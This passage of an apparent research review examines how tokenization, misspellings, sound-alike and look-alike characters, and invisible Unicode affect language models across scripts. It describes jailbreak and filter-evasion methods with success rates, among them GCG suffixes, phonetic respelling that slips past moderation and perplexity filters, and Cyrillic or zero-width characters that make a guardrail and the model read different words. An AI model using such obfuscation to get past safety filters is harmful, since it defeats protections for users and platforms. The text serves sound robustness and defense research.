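Thirteen splits is roughly what four yes-or-no choices allow, so a Gujarati sentence has about four places where Qwen's tokenizer could have split the text differently, compared with about 200 for Gemma's. Many Armenian sentences have exactly one valid split under Qwen's tokenizer, so random retokenization returns the original tokens. An evaluator would record perfect robustness on these sentences because the model's input had not changed.

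Qwen's losses in these seven languages average 9.1%, slightly more than the 8.5% it lost on the same task in the 27 main languages. Ghosh and Jyothi describe the losses as minor, which is true of Gujarati and Telugu but not of the group as a whole. Qwen lost more than three times as much in Malayalam as in Telugu, even though Malayalam has far fewer valid splits. Having fewer splits limits how much retokenization can change a text, but changing a handful of tokens can evidently still hurt performance.

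### Retokenization as a defense

Jain and colleagues tested retokenization as a defense in 2023. They used BPE-dropout, which randomly skips a share of the tokenizer's merges, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". Skipping 0% of the merges gives the canonical split, and skipping 100% leaves only individual characters or bytes.

They tried rates from 20% to 80% on English requests, and 40% worked best. The table gives the attack success rates for the 40% setting, with GCG suffixes and with the harmful request alone.

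| Model | Suffix, no defense | Suffix, dropout | No suffix, no defense | No suffix, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The defense helped on Vicuna and Guanaco, but about half of the attacks still worked. It didn't help on Falcon, where there was little to defend against because the search had optimized the suffixes on the other two models and Falcon complied with most harmful requests without any suffix.

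As a side effect, shown in the last two columns, Vicuna answered nearly twice as many plain harmful requests once dropout had split them up. Jain and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to refuse requests only in their usual tokens. Geh and colleagues later showed, also with English text, that splitting a harmful request in unusual ways can make models less likely to refuse it.

Splitting the text differently affects honest users too. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Prompts also take up more tokens.

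A later test in English suggests that retokenization protects models partly by confusing them. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found it very effective on many small models, although attacks on some model families still succeeded 20% to 60% of the time. In one example, a model misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless answer. This counts as a successful defense, but the same misreading would also spoil the answer to a legitimate question about identity theft.

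### What to expect in other languages

We found no test of retokenization as a defense in languages other than English, and the ten-language comparison by Atil and colleagues didn't include it. We therefore infer the predictions below from the experiments on harmless questions.

Dropout probably worsens a model's answers to honest users more in most languages than in English. If moving token boundaries lowers a model's score by almost nothing in English but by several points in Hungarian or Arabic, dropout should widen the gap between English and those languages. The exact figures won't carry over, since dropout at 40% probably alters a text less than Ghosh and Jyothi's random sampling did, and Vicuna and Guanaco are much older models. With a byte-level tokenizer, dropout can also split a Chinese or Hindi character into bytes that mean nothing alone, which can't happen to an English letter.

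A larger loss of accuracy could look like better protection, because a model that misreads retokenized Hungarian also gives fewer useful answers to harmful requests. To notice this, an evaluator would need to measure accuracy on harmless Hungarian prompts under the same dropout.

Gujarati on Qwen differs because the result should depend on the script of the suffix. If an attacker adds an ASCII suffix to a Gujarati request, the suffix contains many merges that dropout can undo, while the request contains hardly any. Dropout would then break up the attack and leave the request nearly intact, a better result than in English. If the suffix were also in Gujarati, dropout would have almost nothing to break. Jain and colleagues tried something similar in English, using suffixes made of separate characters. Without the defense, these worked less well than ordinary suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco,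 and with it they worked about as well or worse, so such attacks might not be strong.

### When the default split is wrong

In Chinese, the canonical split is sometimes wrong. 海参加工作坊 means "sea cucumber processing workshop", and a reader divides it into 海参 ("sea cucumber"), 加工 ("processing") and 作坊 ("workshop"). A tokenizer can instead pick out 参加 ("take part") and 工作 ("work"), two common words that cross those boundaries. In English, spaces prevent most such errors.

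*Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests models on sentences like this, each with a question that a model can answer only by splitting the sentence into the right words. Making similar English items required deleting spaces, as in "movestable", which a tokenizer splits into "move" and "stable" rather than "moves" and "table". On 231 Chinese items, the error rate was 22% for Baidu's ERNIE-3.5, 32% for GPT-4o and 80% for Qwen-7B.

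These rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary Chinese. Wang and colleagues started from 8,000 word pairs and kept sentences only if Qwen-7B's tokenizer split them wrongly and the model's answer also contained the wrong word. Qwen-7B was therefore bound to score badly.

These results also don't show that the split caused all of the errors. Qwen1.5-72B, a much larger model with the same Chinese vocabulary, had an error rate of only 40%. Wang and colleagues found that on the items it got right and Qwen-7B got wrong, both models had received the same wrong tokens. *ERAS* (Li, 2024) found that Chinese sentiment classifiers make comparable errors even when every character is its own token. Such sentences may be hard to parse however a tokenizer splits them. Giving the models the same sentences with the correct split would show how much the tokens matter, but Wang and colleagues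 didn't try it.

A small result from Zheng and colleagues suggests this experiment would be informative. When they split Chinese questions into single characters, Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell only from 77.8% to 74.2% on general knowledge and from 78.8% to 76.8% on mathematics. A character-level split can't produce a false word, so it might even help on the sentences Wang and colleagues collected.

Mismatched boundaries do more harm at the end of a prompt. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, found that up to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese don't coincide with token boundaries, so a user can finish a word and still stop in the middle of what would normally be a single token. When prompts stopped there, leading models gave the correct continuation about a thousandth of the probability they gave it when the prompt ended on a token boundary. Larger models often did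 worse. Any defense that removes text from the end of a prompt runs the same risk, since in Chinese even a cut between two words can land inside a token.

### Training on varied splits

If models depend on canonical tokens because they have seen nothing else, training them on other splits should help. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. After training on canonical tokens, the model scored 94.0% on them and 29.8 points lower on random splits. Training on ten random splits of each of the 10,000 questions reduced that gap to less than one point and left accuracy on canonical tokens about the same.

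The score of the model trained on canonical tokens fell from 94% to 6.1% on the most damaging split found for each question, while the best model trained on varied splits still scored 69.6%.

Ghosh and Jyothi tried the same remedy across languages, with much less success. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English questions and tested it in all the languages in their study.

| Training | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, random split | Relative drop |
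|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 copies, all canonical | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies, varied splits | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Training in English improved accuracy in the other languages, but the relative drop was the same after training as before. Accuracy on random splits rose by three points, but training on repeated copies of the questions in their canonical form also raised it by almost two. Varied training therefore mostly made the model better at this kind of question, although the paper calls it an effective mitigation. Steger and colleagues may have found a different result because they used a much larger training set, or because they tested the model on the same task and language it had trained on.

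Fine-tuning separately in each language may not be a reliable fix. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) tested BPE-dropout on encoder models, which classify text rather than generate it. Using dropout during pretraining helped when data was scarce, but using it only during fine-tuning sometimes gave worse results than ordinary tokenization in low-resource settings, where developers are least able to pretrain a new model.

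Jain and colleagues suggested in 2023 that dropout during fine-tuning might teach models to refuse harmful requests regardless of how a tokenizer splits them. None of these three training studies tested refusals.

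## Experiments with misspellings and respellings in non-Latin scripts

A misspelling changes both the characters and the tokens of a text, while retokenization changes only the tokens. English robustness tests usually create misspellings by inserting a letter, deleting one, swapping two neighbors or changing a letter's case. In non-Latin scripts, the same edits can have no effect or replace a whole word.

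### What one edit does in five scripts

Devanagari, Arabic, Korean and Chinese scripts have no capital letters, so random capitalization would leave the text unchanged and any model would appear perfectly robust to it. Swapping adjacent characters in Hindi can move a vowel sign to the start of a word, where it has no consonant to attach to. In Arabic, inserting a vowel mark may not create a misspelling, because the marks are optional, but adding one dot can turn حبل ("rope") into جبل ("mountain").

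The table shows one edit per script. The token counts are for ByT5's tokenizer, which makes every byte a token.

| Script | Edit | Code points | Grapheme clusters | Byte tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | ideas → ideaa | 1 of 5 changed | 1 of 5 changed | 1 of 5 changed | A typo |
| Devanagari | बेकार → वेकार | 1 of 5 changed | 1 of 3 changed | 1 of 15 changed | "Useless", with a similar-looking first letter |
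| Arabic | جمل → جُمل | 1 added to 3 | 1 of 3 changed | 2 added to 6 | "Camel" or "sentences" becomes "sentences" |
| Korean | 할아버지 → 하라버지 | 2 of 4 changed | 2 of 4 changed | 4 of 12 changed | "Grandfather", spelled as it sounds |
| Chinese | 海上 → 上海 | 2 of 2 changed | 2 of 2 changed | 6 of 6 changed | "At sea" becomes "Shanghai" |

The same edits can have very different effects with other tokenizers. Under GPT-2's pre-tokenization rule, adding the Arabic vowel mark alone splits its word from one piece into three. The Hindi word has five pieces both before and after the edit.

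Researchers who test several scripts have to redesign their edits for each one. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), a test of how faithfully vision-language models transcribe altered text, changes words of at least four characters in English and Korean but uses four-character windows in Chinese. It draws Chinese replacements from 3,500 common characters and Korean ones from 11,172 syllables. The paper describes those syllables as commonly used, but 11,172 is the number of all possible syllables. A random replacement is therefore always a familiar character in Chinese but often a meaningless syllable in Korean.

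Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, simulated typing slips on each language's own keyboard. They tested 18 open models in 12 languages and ten scripts, but left out Chinese, Japanese and Korean to focus on alphabets. Native readers found the Hindi typos natural in 9.4 of 15 sentences on average, against 6.7 for random edits. In Arabic, the keyboard typos seemed no more natural than random edits (6.0 against 6.6). The models performed better on keyboard typos than on random edits, possibly because their training text contains real typos. Tests with random edits may therefore exaggerate the harm from ordinary mistakes.

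### Sound-alikes and look-alikes in 12 Indian languages

In *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2025) designed edits specifically for Indic scripts. Their 12 languages use nine scripts and belong to three families: Indo-Aryan (such as Hindi and Bengali), Dravidian (such as Tamil and Telugu) and Sino-Tibetan (only Bodo).

The sound-based edits replace a short vowel with its long version, a consonant with another formed at the same place in the mouth, or one "s"-like sound with another. The team worked out these pairs for Devanagari with linguists, then converted them automatically to the other scripts. The shape-based edits swap similar-looking characters from a hand-made list, such as घ ("gha") and ध ("dha"), or reverse the order of two joined consonants. For comparison, random edits replace any vowel with any other vowel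 and any consonant with any other consonant.

The attack finds the words that most affect a classifier's answer, then changes one character in each, starting with the most important word, until the answer flips. The table gives average accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | Unchanged | Look-alikes | Sound-alikes | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERT v2 | 93.7% | 46.2% | 27.6% | 19.4% |
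| MuRIL | 85.5% | 23.4% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| XLM-R | 81.4% | 37.3% | 23.7% | 17.6% |
| mBERT | 63.6% | 20.8% | 15.0% | 8.2% |

Accuracy falls below the 50% expected from guessing because the attack searches for edits that produce wrong answers, so these figures are weak evidence of how often an accidental typo would cause an error. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, IndicBERT's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 32.0% with look-alikes and 26.8% with sound-alikes. On the third, recognizing paraphrases, the classifiers scored only 56% to 61% before any attack. The drops are hard to interpret because those scores were already close to guessing on a yes-or-no task.

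Ghosh and colleagues think random letters did more damage because the attack had more candidates to try. With IndicBERT, a Hindi word had on average 3.8 random candidates, 2.7 sound-alikes and 1.1 look-alikes. This difference probably explains much of why look-alikes did less damage, but it doesn't fully explain why random letters did more damage than sound-alikes. When the attack replaced only consonants at random, it had fewer candidates than the sound-alike attack in 11 of the 12 languages, but it still did more damage in nine of them.

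Random letters also made the text harder for people. Native speakers judged 50 altered reviews per method in Hindi and Bengali. In Bengali, the share they labeled correctly fell from 98% to 68% with random letters, from 94% to 80% with look-alikes and from 91% to 82% with sound-alikes. Some of the successful attacks had therefore changed or obscured the meaning. The comparison favored the sound-alikes, because the judges heard recordings of them instead of reading them.

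The attacks' effects differed even among languages that share a script. Hindi, Marathi and Bodo all use Devanagari, but sound-alikes reduced IndicBERT's accuracy to 29% in Hindi, 33% in Marathi and 14% in Bodo. Bodo's accuracy may be lowest because it has the least training data of the three. With look-alikes, accuracy was 52% to 62% in the four Dravidian languages and 30% to 46% in the other eight. Ghosh and colleagues point out that Dravidian words are longer, so one changed character is a smaller part of each word.

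An edit designed for one script may change very little in another, as happened with Tamil. Sound-based consonant edits lowered IndicBERT's score in Tamil only from 94.8% to 92.2%, while no other language kept more than 56%. Tamil uses one letter for sounds that Devanagari writes with four, so the converted list contained almost no substitutions. Random consonant edits lowered the Tamil score to 23.5%, so testing only the sound-based ones would have made Tamil seem nearly immune to consonant changes.

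The mBERT results exclude Odia because that model's tokenizer turns the script into unknown tokens. The four classifiers have at most 278 million parameters. A larger version of XLM-R was more robust, but the study did not cover chatbots or refusals.

### Chinese characters that sound or look alike

In a comparable test in Chinese, *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) altered the offensive terms in about 2,500 comments in eight ways and asked nine large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, whether each comment was toxic. Each method changed between 27% and 29% of a comment's characters on average. The detection rates below are averages over the nine models, with instructions in Chinese.

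| Change | Readability, from 1 to 5 | Toxic comments detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | not rated | 86% |
| Traditional characters for simplified ones | 4.5 | 90% |
| Full pinyin (the sound in Latin letters) | 4.4 | 79% |
| Characters in a different order | 3.8 | 77% |
| Emoji | 3.9 | 74% |
| Characters split into their components | 3.5 | 69% |
| Look-alike characters | 3.7 | 69% |
| First letters of the pinyin | 3.5 | 57% |
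| Sound-alike characters | 4.2 | 51% |

The share of changed characters predicts almost nothing about how much detection falls. Traditional characters have different code points but write the same words, and the models presumably saw plenty of them in training. Sound-alikes reduced detection more than any other change. People can read them nearly as easily as traditional characters, because they can pronounce them and recognize the phrase, but the model receives tokens for unrelated words and has to infer the pronunciation.

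The language of the instructions also affected detection. GPT-4o detected an average of 73% of altered comments when the instructions were in Chinese and 44% when they were in English. For unaltered comments, the difference was only four percentage points. A tester who used only English instructions would have attributed too much of the drop in detection to the character changes.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on ten altered examples. Its detection of split characters rose from 59% to 98%, but the share of harmless comments it flagged rose from 3% to 31%. Native speakers checked the fine-tuned models' explanations and found that the models had misread 74% of the split-character cases. The model had apparently learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of toxicity.

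Many Chinese characters have several pronunciations, which also makes sound-alikes harder to define. *Phun-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on Chinese pronunciation, avoids this problem by using only characters with one pronunciation when it alters idioms.

### Korean spellings that native speakers can still read

Korean writers can change one letter inside a syllable block, move a consonant into the next block or replace part of a block with a similar-looking symbol. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected such tricks from travel-site reviews and turned them into rules. They then applied two to four kinds of change to each sentence in a set of toxic and neutral comments.

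An XLM-R classifier trained on unaltered comments had an F1 score of 95.1 on unaltered comments and 53.7 on altered ones. F1 penalizes both missed toxic comments and false alarms. Training on altered comments raised the score on altered comments to 89.6 and the score on unaltered ones slightly, to 96.3. This training used about 5,500 sets of paired toxic and neutral sentences, compared with ten examples in the Chinese fine-tuning, so the model had far more chances to learn the difference between strange spelling and offensive meaning.

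The team also asked models to restore altered neutral sentences, and scored the results from 0 to 100 on overlap with the original spelling. Three native speakers averaged 82. GPT-4.1 scored 42 without examples and 53 with five, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 15, and 36 after fine-tuning. On a measure closer to meaning, GPT-4.1 scored 87 with examples and the native speakers 96, which suggests that GPT-4.1 recovered more of the meaning than its spelling scores indicate.

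Sound-based changes caused the fewest errors of the five kinds tested in Korean, but they reduced detection the most in Chinese. Korean sound-alikes usually keep most of a word's letters, while a Chinese sound-alike may look completely different from the original. The Korean ranking is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single fine-tuned classifier originally built for English and because each sentence combined several kinds of change.

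### Vowel marks, dots and dialect spellings in Arabic

In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) attacked five BERT-type classifiers that label tweets as positive or negative. They added vowel marks, replaced letters with similar-looking ones that often differ only in their dots, or respelled words to match another dialect.

| Model | Unchanged | Vowel marks | Similar letters | Dialect spellings |
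|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 91% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 64% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 65% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 80% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 97% |

The dialect spellings changed 28% of the text and lowered AraBERT's accuracy by three points, while the vowel marks changed 15% and lowered it by 92 points. The difference between models is just as large, although all five were tested on Arabic script. Alajmi and colleagues attribute MARBERT's robustness to its training on tweets, which contain many dialects and mix Arabic with other scripts.

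AraBERT's weakness to vowel marks may result more from a lack of preparation than from Arabic itself. The original tweets contained no such marks, so the classifiers had not learned to handle them during fine-tuning. Deleting optional marks before tokenization would undo the attack completely, whereas training AraBERT on altered examples raised its accuracy only to 23%. Some added marks may also have produced a different word, in which case a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

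### Why equal edit distances are not equal attacks

Researchers often limit an attack by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. This distance depends on which units of text they count. Deleting the first syllable of 한국 ("Korea") takes one edit or three, depending on which of Unicode's two forms of Hangul the text uses.

A limit of one edit also gives an attacker more choice in a larger script. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* gives an upper bound on the number of texts within one edit of a text of length $n$, for an alphabet of $a$ characters:

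$$(a+1)(2n+1).$$

For a 40-character English sentence using 26 letters and a space, the bound is 2,268 texts. For a 14-character Chinese sentence using 3,500 common characters, it is 101,529. Most of those Chinese texts are nonsense, but an automated search can discard them and keep the few that cause the model to make an error. Each edit also changes a larger share of the Chinese sentence, 7% compared with 2.5% of the English one.

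The number of edits also doesn't measure their effect on a reader. Arabic has a character that stretches the line between two letters. *ALHD* (2025), a dataset for detecting machine-written Arabic, notes that this character lengthens a word without changing its meaning. Adding it counts as one edit, and so does adding the dot that turns "rope" into "mountain". A model that keeps its answer after the first edit is robust, but one that keeps its answer after the second may have failed to detect that the question changed.

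Human ratings are a better guide to how small an edit is, but they don't measure how dangerous it is. Replacing Chinese characters with sound-alikes changes a text little for a reader but a lot for a model, which is why people do it to avoid moderation.

### Respelled words and failed refusals

The studies above measure wrong labels and unrecovered text, while *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) measures refusals. It tests 460 harmful requests in English, in a Hindi-English mixture, and in a Hindi-English mixture with sensitive words respelled by sound, as someone might text "dezain" for "design". All three versions use Latin letters, so the study concerns spelling and language more than script.

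| Model | English | Mixed | Mixed and respelled | Relevant answers, respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 25% | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 74% |

The first three numeric columns show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of non-refusals that addressed the request. Respelling clearly helped the attack on GPT-4o-mini and Llama, which still interpreted nearly every request correctly. On Gemma it reduced both the success rate and the relevance of the answers, probably because the model interpreted fewer requests correctly.

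Respelling also weakened two defenses. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 61% of the English requests and 7% of the respelled ones. GPT-2's average perplexity was 420 on the respelled harmful requests and 440 on harmless requests in the same style, compared with 23 and 26 in English. A perplexity filter strict enough to stop the attack would therefore block harmless users who write this way.

Aswal and Jaiswal call tokenization the root cause. Their main evidence is an attribution analysis of Llama, which estimates how much each input token contributes to a refusal. The sensitive words in their example had high scores in the English and mixed versions, but in the respelled version the tokenizer split them into fragments with low scores.

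This is a correlation, and the team's selection of cases makes it look stronger. They analyzed only requests where the mixed version usually failed and the respelled version usually worked. Requests with equally fragmented words that Llama still refused might have shown the same low scores. The versions in the published example also differ in more than fragmentation. A Hindi translation replaced one of the sensitive words, and several other words changed from English to Hindi.

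A second analysis makes it less likely that fragmentation simply prevents the model from recognizing the words. The team trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless English requests, then applied them to respelled ones. Accuracy was near 50% at the input, about 99% in layers 7 to 17 and near 50% again in the last layers. The model had apparently recovered the meaning by the middle layers. It is unclear whether it then lost the information or stored it in a form that the English classifiers couldn't detect.

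The third experiment tests the team's other explanation, a gap in safety training, rather than tokenization. The team froze Llama's first layers and trained the later ones to respond to respelled requests as they would to the English versions. With the tokenizer unchanged, the attack's success rate on a new set of 521 requests fell from 46% to 22%. The model can therefore refuse requests with fragmented words if its training has covered such spellings, which supports the safety-training explanation.

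Fragmentation may still contribute, since Geh and colleagues weakened refusals without misspelling anything. An experimenter could measure its contribution here by splitting the correctly spelled sensitive words into as many tokens as the respelled versions and comparing the refusal rates.

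## Look-alike and invisible characters, and what normalization removes

Some Unicode characters look like ordinary letters, and others are invisible. Using them changes a text's code points but leaves its appearance the same or nearly so, so a close reader who would see a misspelling can miss them. Software can remove many of these characters before the text reaches a model, but it can also damage ordinary Persian, Russian or Thai text.

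### What each kind of character does

| Character | What a reader sees | UTF-8 bytes | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic "а" in an English word | An ordinary "a" | 2 | Unchanged |
| Full-width Latin letter | A wide letter | 3 | Plain letter |
| Mathematical bold letter | A bold letter | 4 | Plain letter |
| Zero-width space, joiner or non-joiner | Usually nothing | 3 | Unchanged |
| Variation selector | Nothing, or another form of the previous character | 3 or 4 | Unchanged |
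| Tag character | Nothing | 4 | Unchanged |

NFC, the milder form of normalization, changes none of these.

A zero-width joiner makes neighboring characters connect, and a non-joiner keeps them apart. The 256 variation selectors select a form of the character before them, such as the color emoji or the plain-text version of a warning sign. Tag characters were a way to label a passage's language invisibly. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* now lists that use as deprecated, but the characters are still used in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales.

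The resulting tokens depend on the tokenizer. If "paypal" contains one Cyrillic "а", ByT5 receives seven tokens instead of six. Qwen 3's tokenizer has tokens for Cyrillic letters and common groups of them. Firestone and colleagues show it splitting the Serbian word "Град" ("city") into "Г" and "рад". The tokenizer probably has no tokens that mix Cyrillic with Latin, so a lone Cyrillic letter splits an English word into separate tokens. XGLM's NFKC step leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged, but it turns "paypal" in bold Unicode letters back into the plain word. ByT5 receives 24 tokens for the bold version.

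### When a filter and a model read different words

Many services screen prompts with a small classifier before the main model answers them, and the two models often have different tokenizers. According to Firestone and colleagues, a tokenizer that can't represent a character can fail, drop the character or replace it.

Suppose both "a"s in "paypal" are Cyrillic. A filter whose tokenizer drops Cyrillic letters receives "pypl", while another filter's tokenizer might replace the whole word with a single unknown token. A byte-level model behind either filter receives every letter and may well interpret the word as "paypal". Published tests have found that altered text can get past guardrails because of such differences between the filter and the model.

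Normalization can cause the same mismatch if only one of the two tokenizers applies NFKC. Programs that check for look-alikes also differ in how they prepare the text. In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, the developer paultendo found that before checking, Chromium splits accented letters into their parts, Rust combines them, and Django does neither.

A filter and the model behind it can process the same text differently even without an attacker. If the filter's tokenizer has no Ethiopic letters in its vocabulary, it turns an Amharic prompt into a row of unknown tokens. The filter then has almost no basis for telling a harmful prompt from a harmless one, though the model may interpret both correctly.

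### How well models read text full of invisible characters

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots, so they inserted one, two or three random variation selectors after every visible character, including spaces. The question looks the same on screen, but with one selector per letter, "the" becomes six tokens. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

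| Model | No selectors | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Splitting words into smaller tokens explains little of the loss. When Zhuo and colleagues made every character its own token but inserted nothing, Llama 3.1 70B still scored 88.3%. The models' main difficulty was ignoring the inserted characters, and this was harder when those characters varied. Qwen3 30B scored 67.1% when the inserted selectors were all the same and 2.2% when they came from the full set of 256.

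Inserting visible characters did more harm than inserting invisible ones, sometimes because of the tokenizer. Qwen3 30B scored only 3.2% with one letter "A" inserted after every character, lower than with two. The tokenizer had merged many of the single "A"s with neighboring characters into misleading tokens. When every character was forced to be a separate token, one "A" no longer did more harm than two.

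Models recovered some of the lost accuracy when they saw one example of writing out the clean question before solving it, which Llama rarely tried without the example. With one selector per character, the example raised Llama's score from 10.0% to 50.8% and that of Qwen3 30B without thinking from 43.4% to 78.8%. The models wrote the restored text in whole words rather than letter by letter, which suggests they had understood the words before rewriting them.

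Qwen3 30B did significantly better on a Chinese translation of the problems. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that this is because each Chinese character carries more information. The Chinese version also has fewer characters, so it received fewer selectors. Length matters a good deal here, since adding irrelevant background to the English problems lowered accuracy with one selector from 57.5% to as little as 22.3% but did not affect accuracy on clean text. Qwen's instructions were in Chinese for both versions, so they were in a different language from the English problems.

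The study covers mathematics and programming, not refusals, and its noise is far denser than stray invisible characters in a real message. More recent models were hard to confuse in a smaller test of look-alikes. paultendo's *The new DDoS* replaced 57.5% of the lowercase letters in an invented English contract with look-alikes. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both interpreted the key clause correctly in all three runs, although the prompt grew from 881 to 4,567 tokens for GPT-5.2 and from 975 to 5,209 for Sonnet. With lighter changes, GPT-5.2 never mentioned the odd characters while reviewing the contract and Sonnet mentioned them in four of five runs, but both found them when asked to look.

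### Requests that a model should refuse

A model has to understand an altered request before it can give a harmful answer. *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension* (2024) tested 15 models on 38 unusual character sets, including many kinds of styled letters, and classified each result as a jailbreak, a hallucination or a failure to understand. Llama 2 70B failed to understand 31 of the sets and produced one jailbreak, while GPT-4o understood all of them and produced 30 jailbreaks. Good comprehension didn't always lead to jailbreaks. Llama 3 70B failed to understand only two sets, but it produced 11 jailbreaks and 25 hallucinations. These models are now old, so the pattern is more useful than the rates.

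In *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, Sarabamoun (2025) tested many alterations of ten requests, mostly in English, on seven open models. The average success rate was 54.2% for inserting zero-width characters and 58.7% for substituting look-alikes from other scripts. The table gives rates for the two broader groups that include these attacks.

| Model | Invisible and control characters | Look-alike and styled letters |
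|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 28% | 26% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 52% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 82% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 84% | 80% |

These figures can't show how much the characters contributed, because Sarabamoun reports no success rate for the unaltered requests. A Mistral 7B model complied with most of Aswal and Jaiswal's harmful requests in normal English spelling, so look-alikes may not be the reason for much of its 92% here. The scoring relied mainly on keywords, a method that can count a confused answer as harmful. The results also depend heavily on which base requests Sarabamoun chose, since there were only ten.

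The differences between models are large, but tokenizers don't explain all of them. DeepSeek built the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of R1 on Qwen 2.5 models, which share a vocabulary, but attacks using invisible characters succeeded 82% of the time on the 14B version and 56% on the 32B version.

### What the confusables data adds

NFKC leaves a Cyrillic "а" alone because it is a different letter from the Latin "a", not a styled version of it. Detecting it requires a list of characters that look alike. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), also known as UTS 39, supplies such a list, called the confusables data, and a way to compare two strings:

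1. Split accented letters into their parts.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with the standard representative of its look-alike group.
4. Split accented letters again.

Two strings look alike if Unicode's look-alike mapping turns them into the same string, called a "skeleton". Comparing skeletons works well for checking whether a new username imitates an existing one, but a prompt has no original to compare it with. The Unicode Consortium warns against using skeletons as normalized text, and sending them to a model in place of the prompt would garble ordinary writing. The mapping groups the digit "1" and the capital "I" with the small "l", so "Invoice 11" becomes "lnvoice ll".

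NFKC and the confusables data can also conflict. The old-fashioned long "ſ" is a form of "s" but looks like an "f", so NFKC turns it into "s" and the confusables data turns it into "f". In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo found 31 such conflicts, which disappear if NFKC runs first.

The same article's figure of 613 entries still meaningful after NFKC, out of roughly 6,565, applies only to someone protecting Latin text. By the article's own counts, about 1,400 entries map a single character to a Latin letter or digit. NFKC handles 797 of these and leaves 605, to which paultendo added eight to reach 613. The other 5,000 or so entries are excluded because they don't map to a single Latin letter or digit. A filter built from the shortened list would therefore miss look-alike pairs within Arabic or Devanagari.

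The full list also has gaps. By comparing how characters appear in common fonts, paultendo found 793 more pairs, many of them pairs of Latin letters. The Unicode Consortium gives an example from Tamil, where the word "shri" can begin with either of two letters that normally look different. The two spellings look identical on some very common platforms, but the data doesn't link them.

Another approach is to flag words that mix scripts. This catches "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а", but not a word made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes. It also misses mathematical bold letters, because Unicode doesn't assign them to any one script.

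### When cleaning changes the message

A Persian speaker might ask a chatbot to write a letter to their landlord:

نامه‌ای به صاحبخانه‌ام بنویس

The first word, نامه‌ای ("a letter"), contains a zero-width non-joiner. Deleting it produces نامهای ("names"). The Unicode Consortium uses this pair as an example. The word for "my landlord" also contains a non-joiner and is misspelled without it. The request then reads roughly as "write names to my landlord". A capable model may still guess the meaning, since many people omit these characters when typing, but the filter has introduced an error into a correctly spelled request.

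The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is also incorrect without its non-joiner. In Sinhala, the "Sri" of "Sri Lanka" needs a joiner to appear in its accepted form. Software meant to support these scripts can mishandle such words. *grapheme-kit* (Nisfer, Kavindya and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard libraries split the Sinhala "Sri" into two grapheme clusters, although readers see one.

Deleting joiners also splits the emoji for a woman working at a computer into separate emoji for a woman and a laptop. Deleting tag characters turns the Scottish flag emoji into a plain black flag. Removing variation selectors can change the form of a Chinese character in a Japanese person's name.

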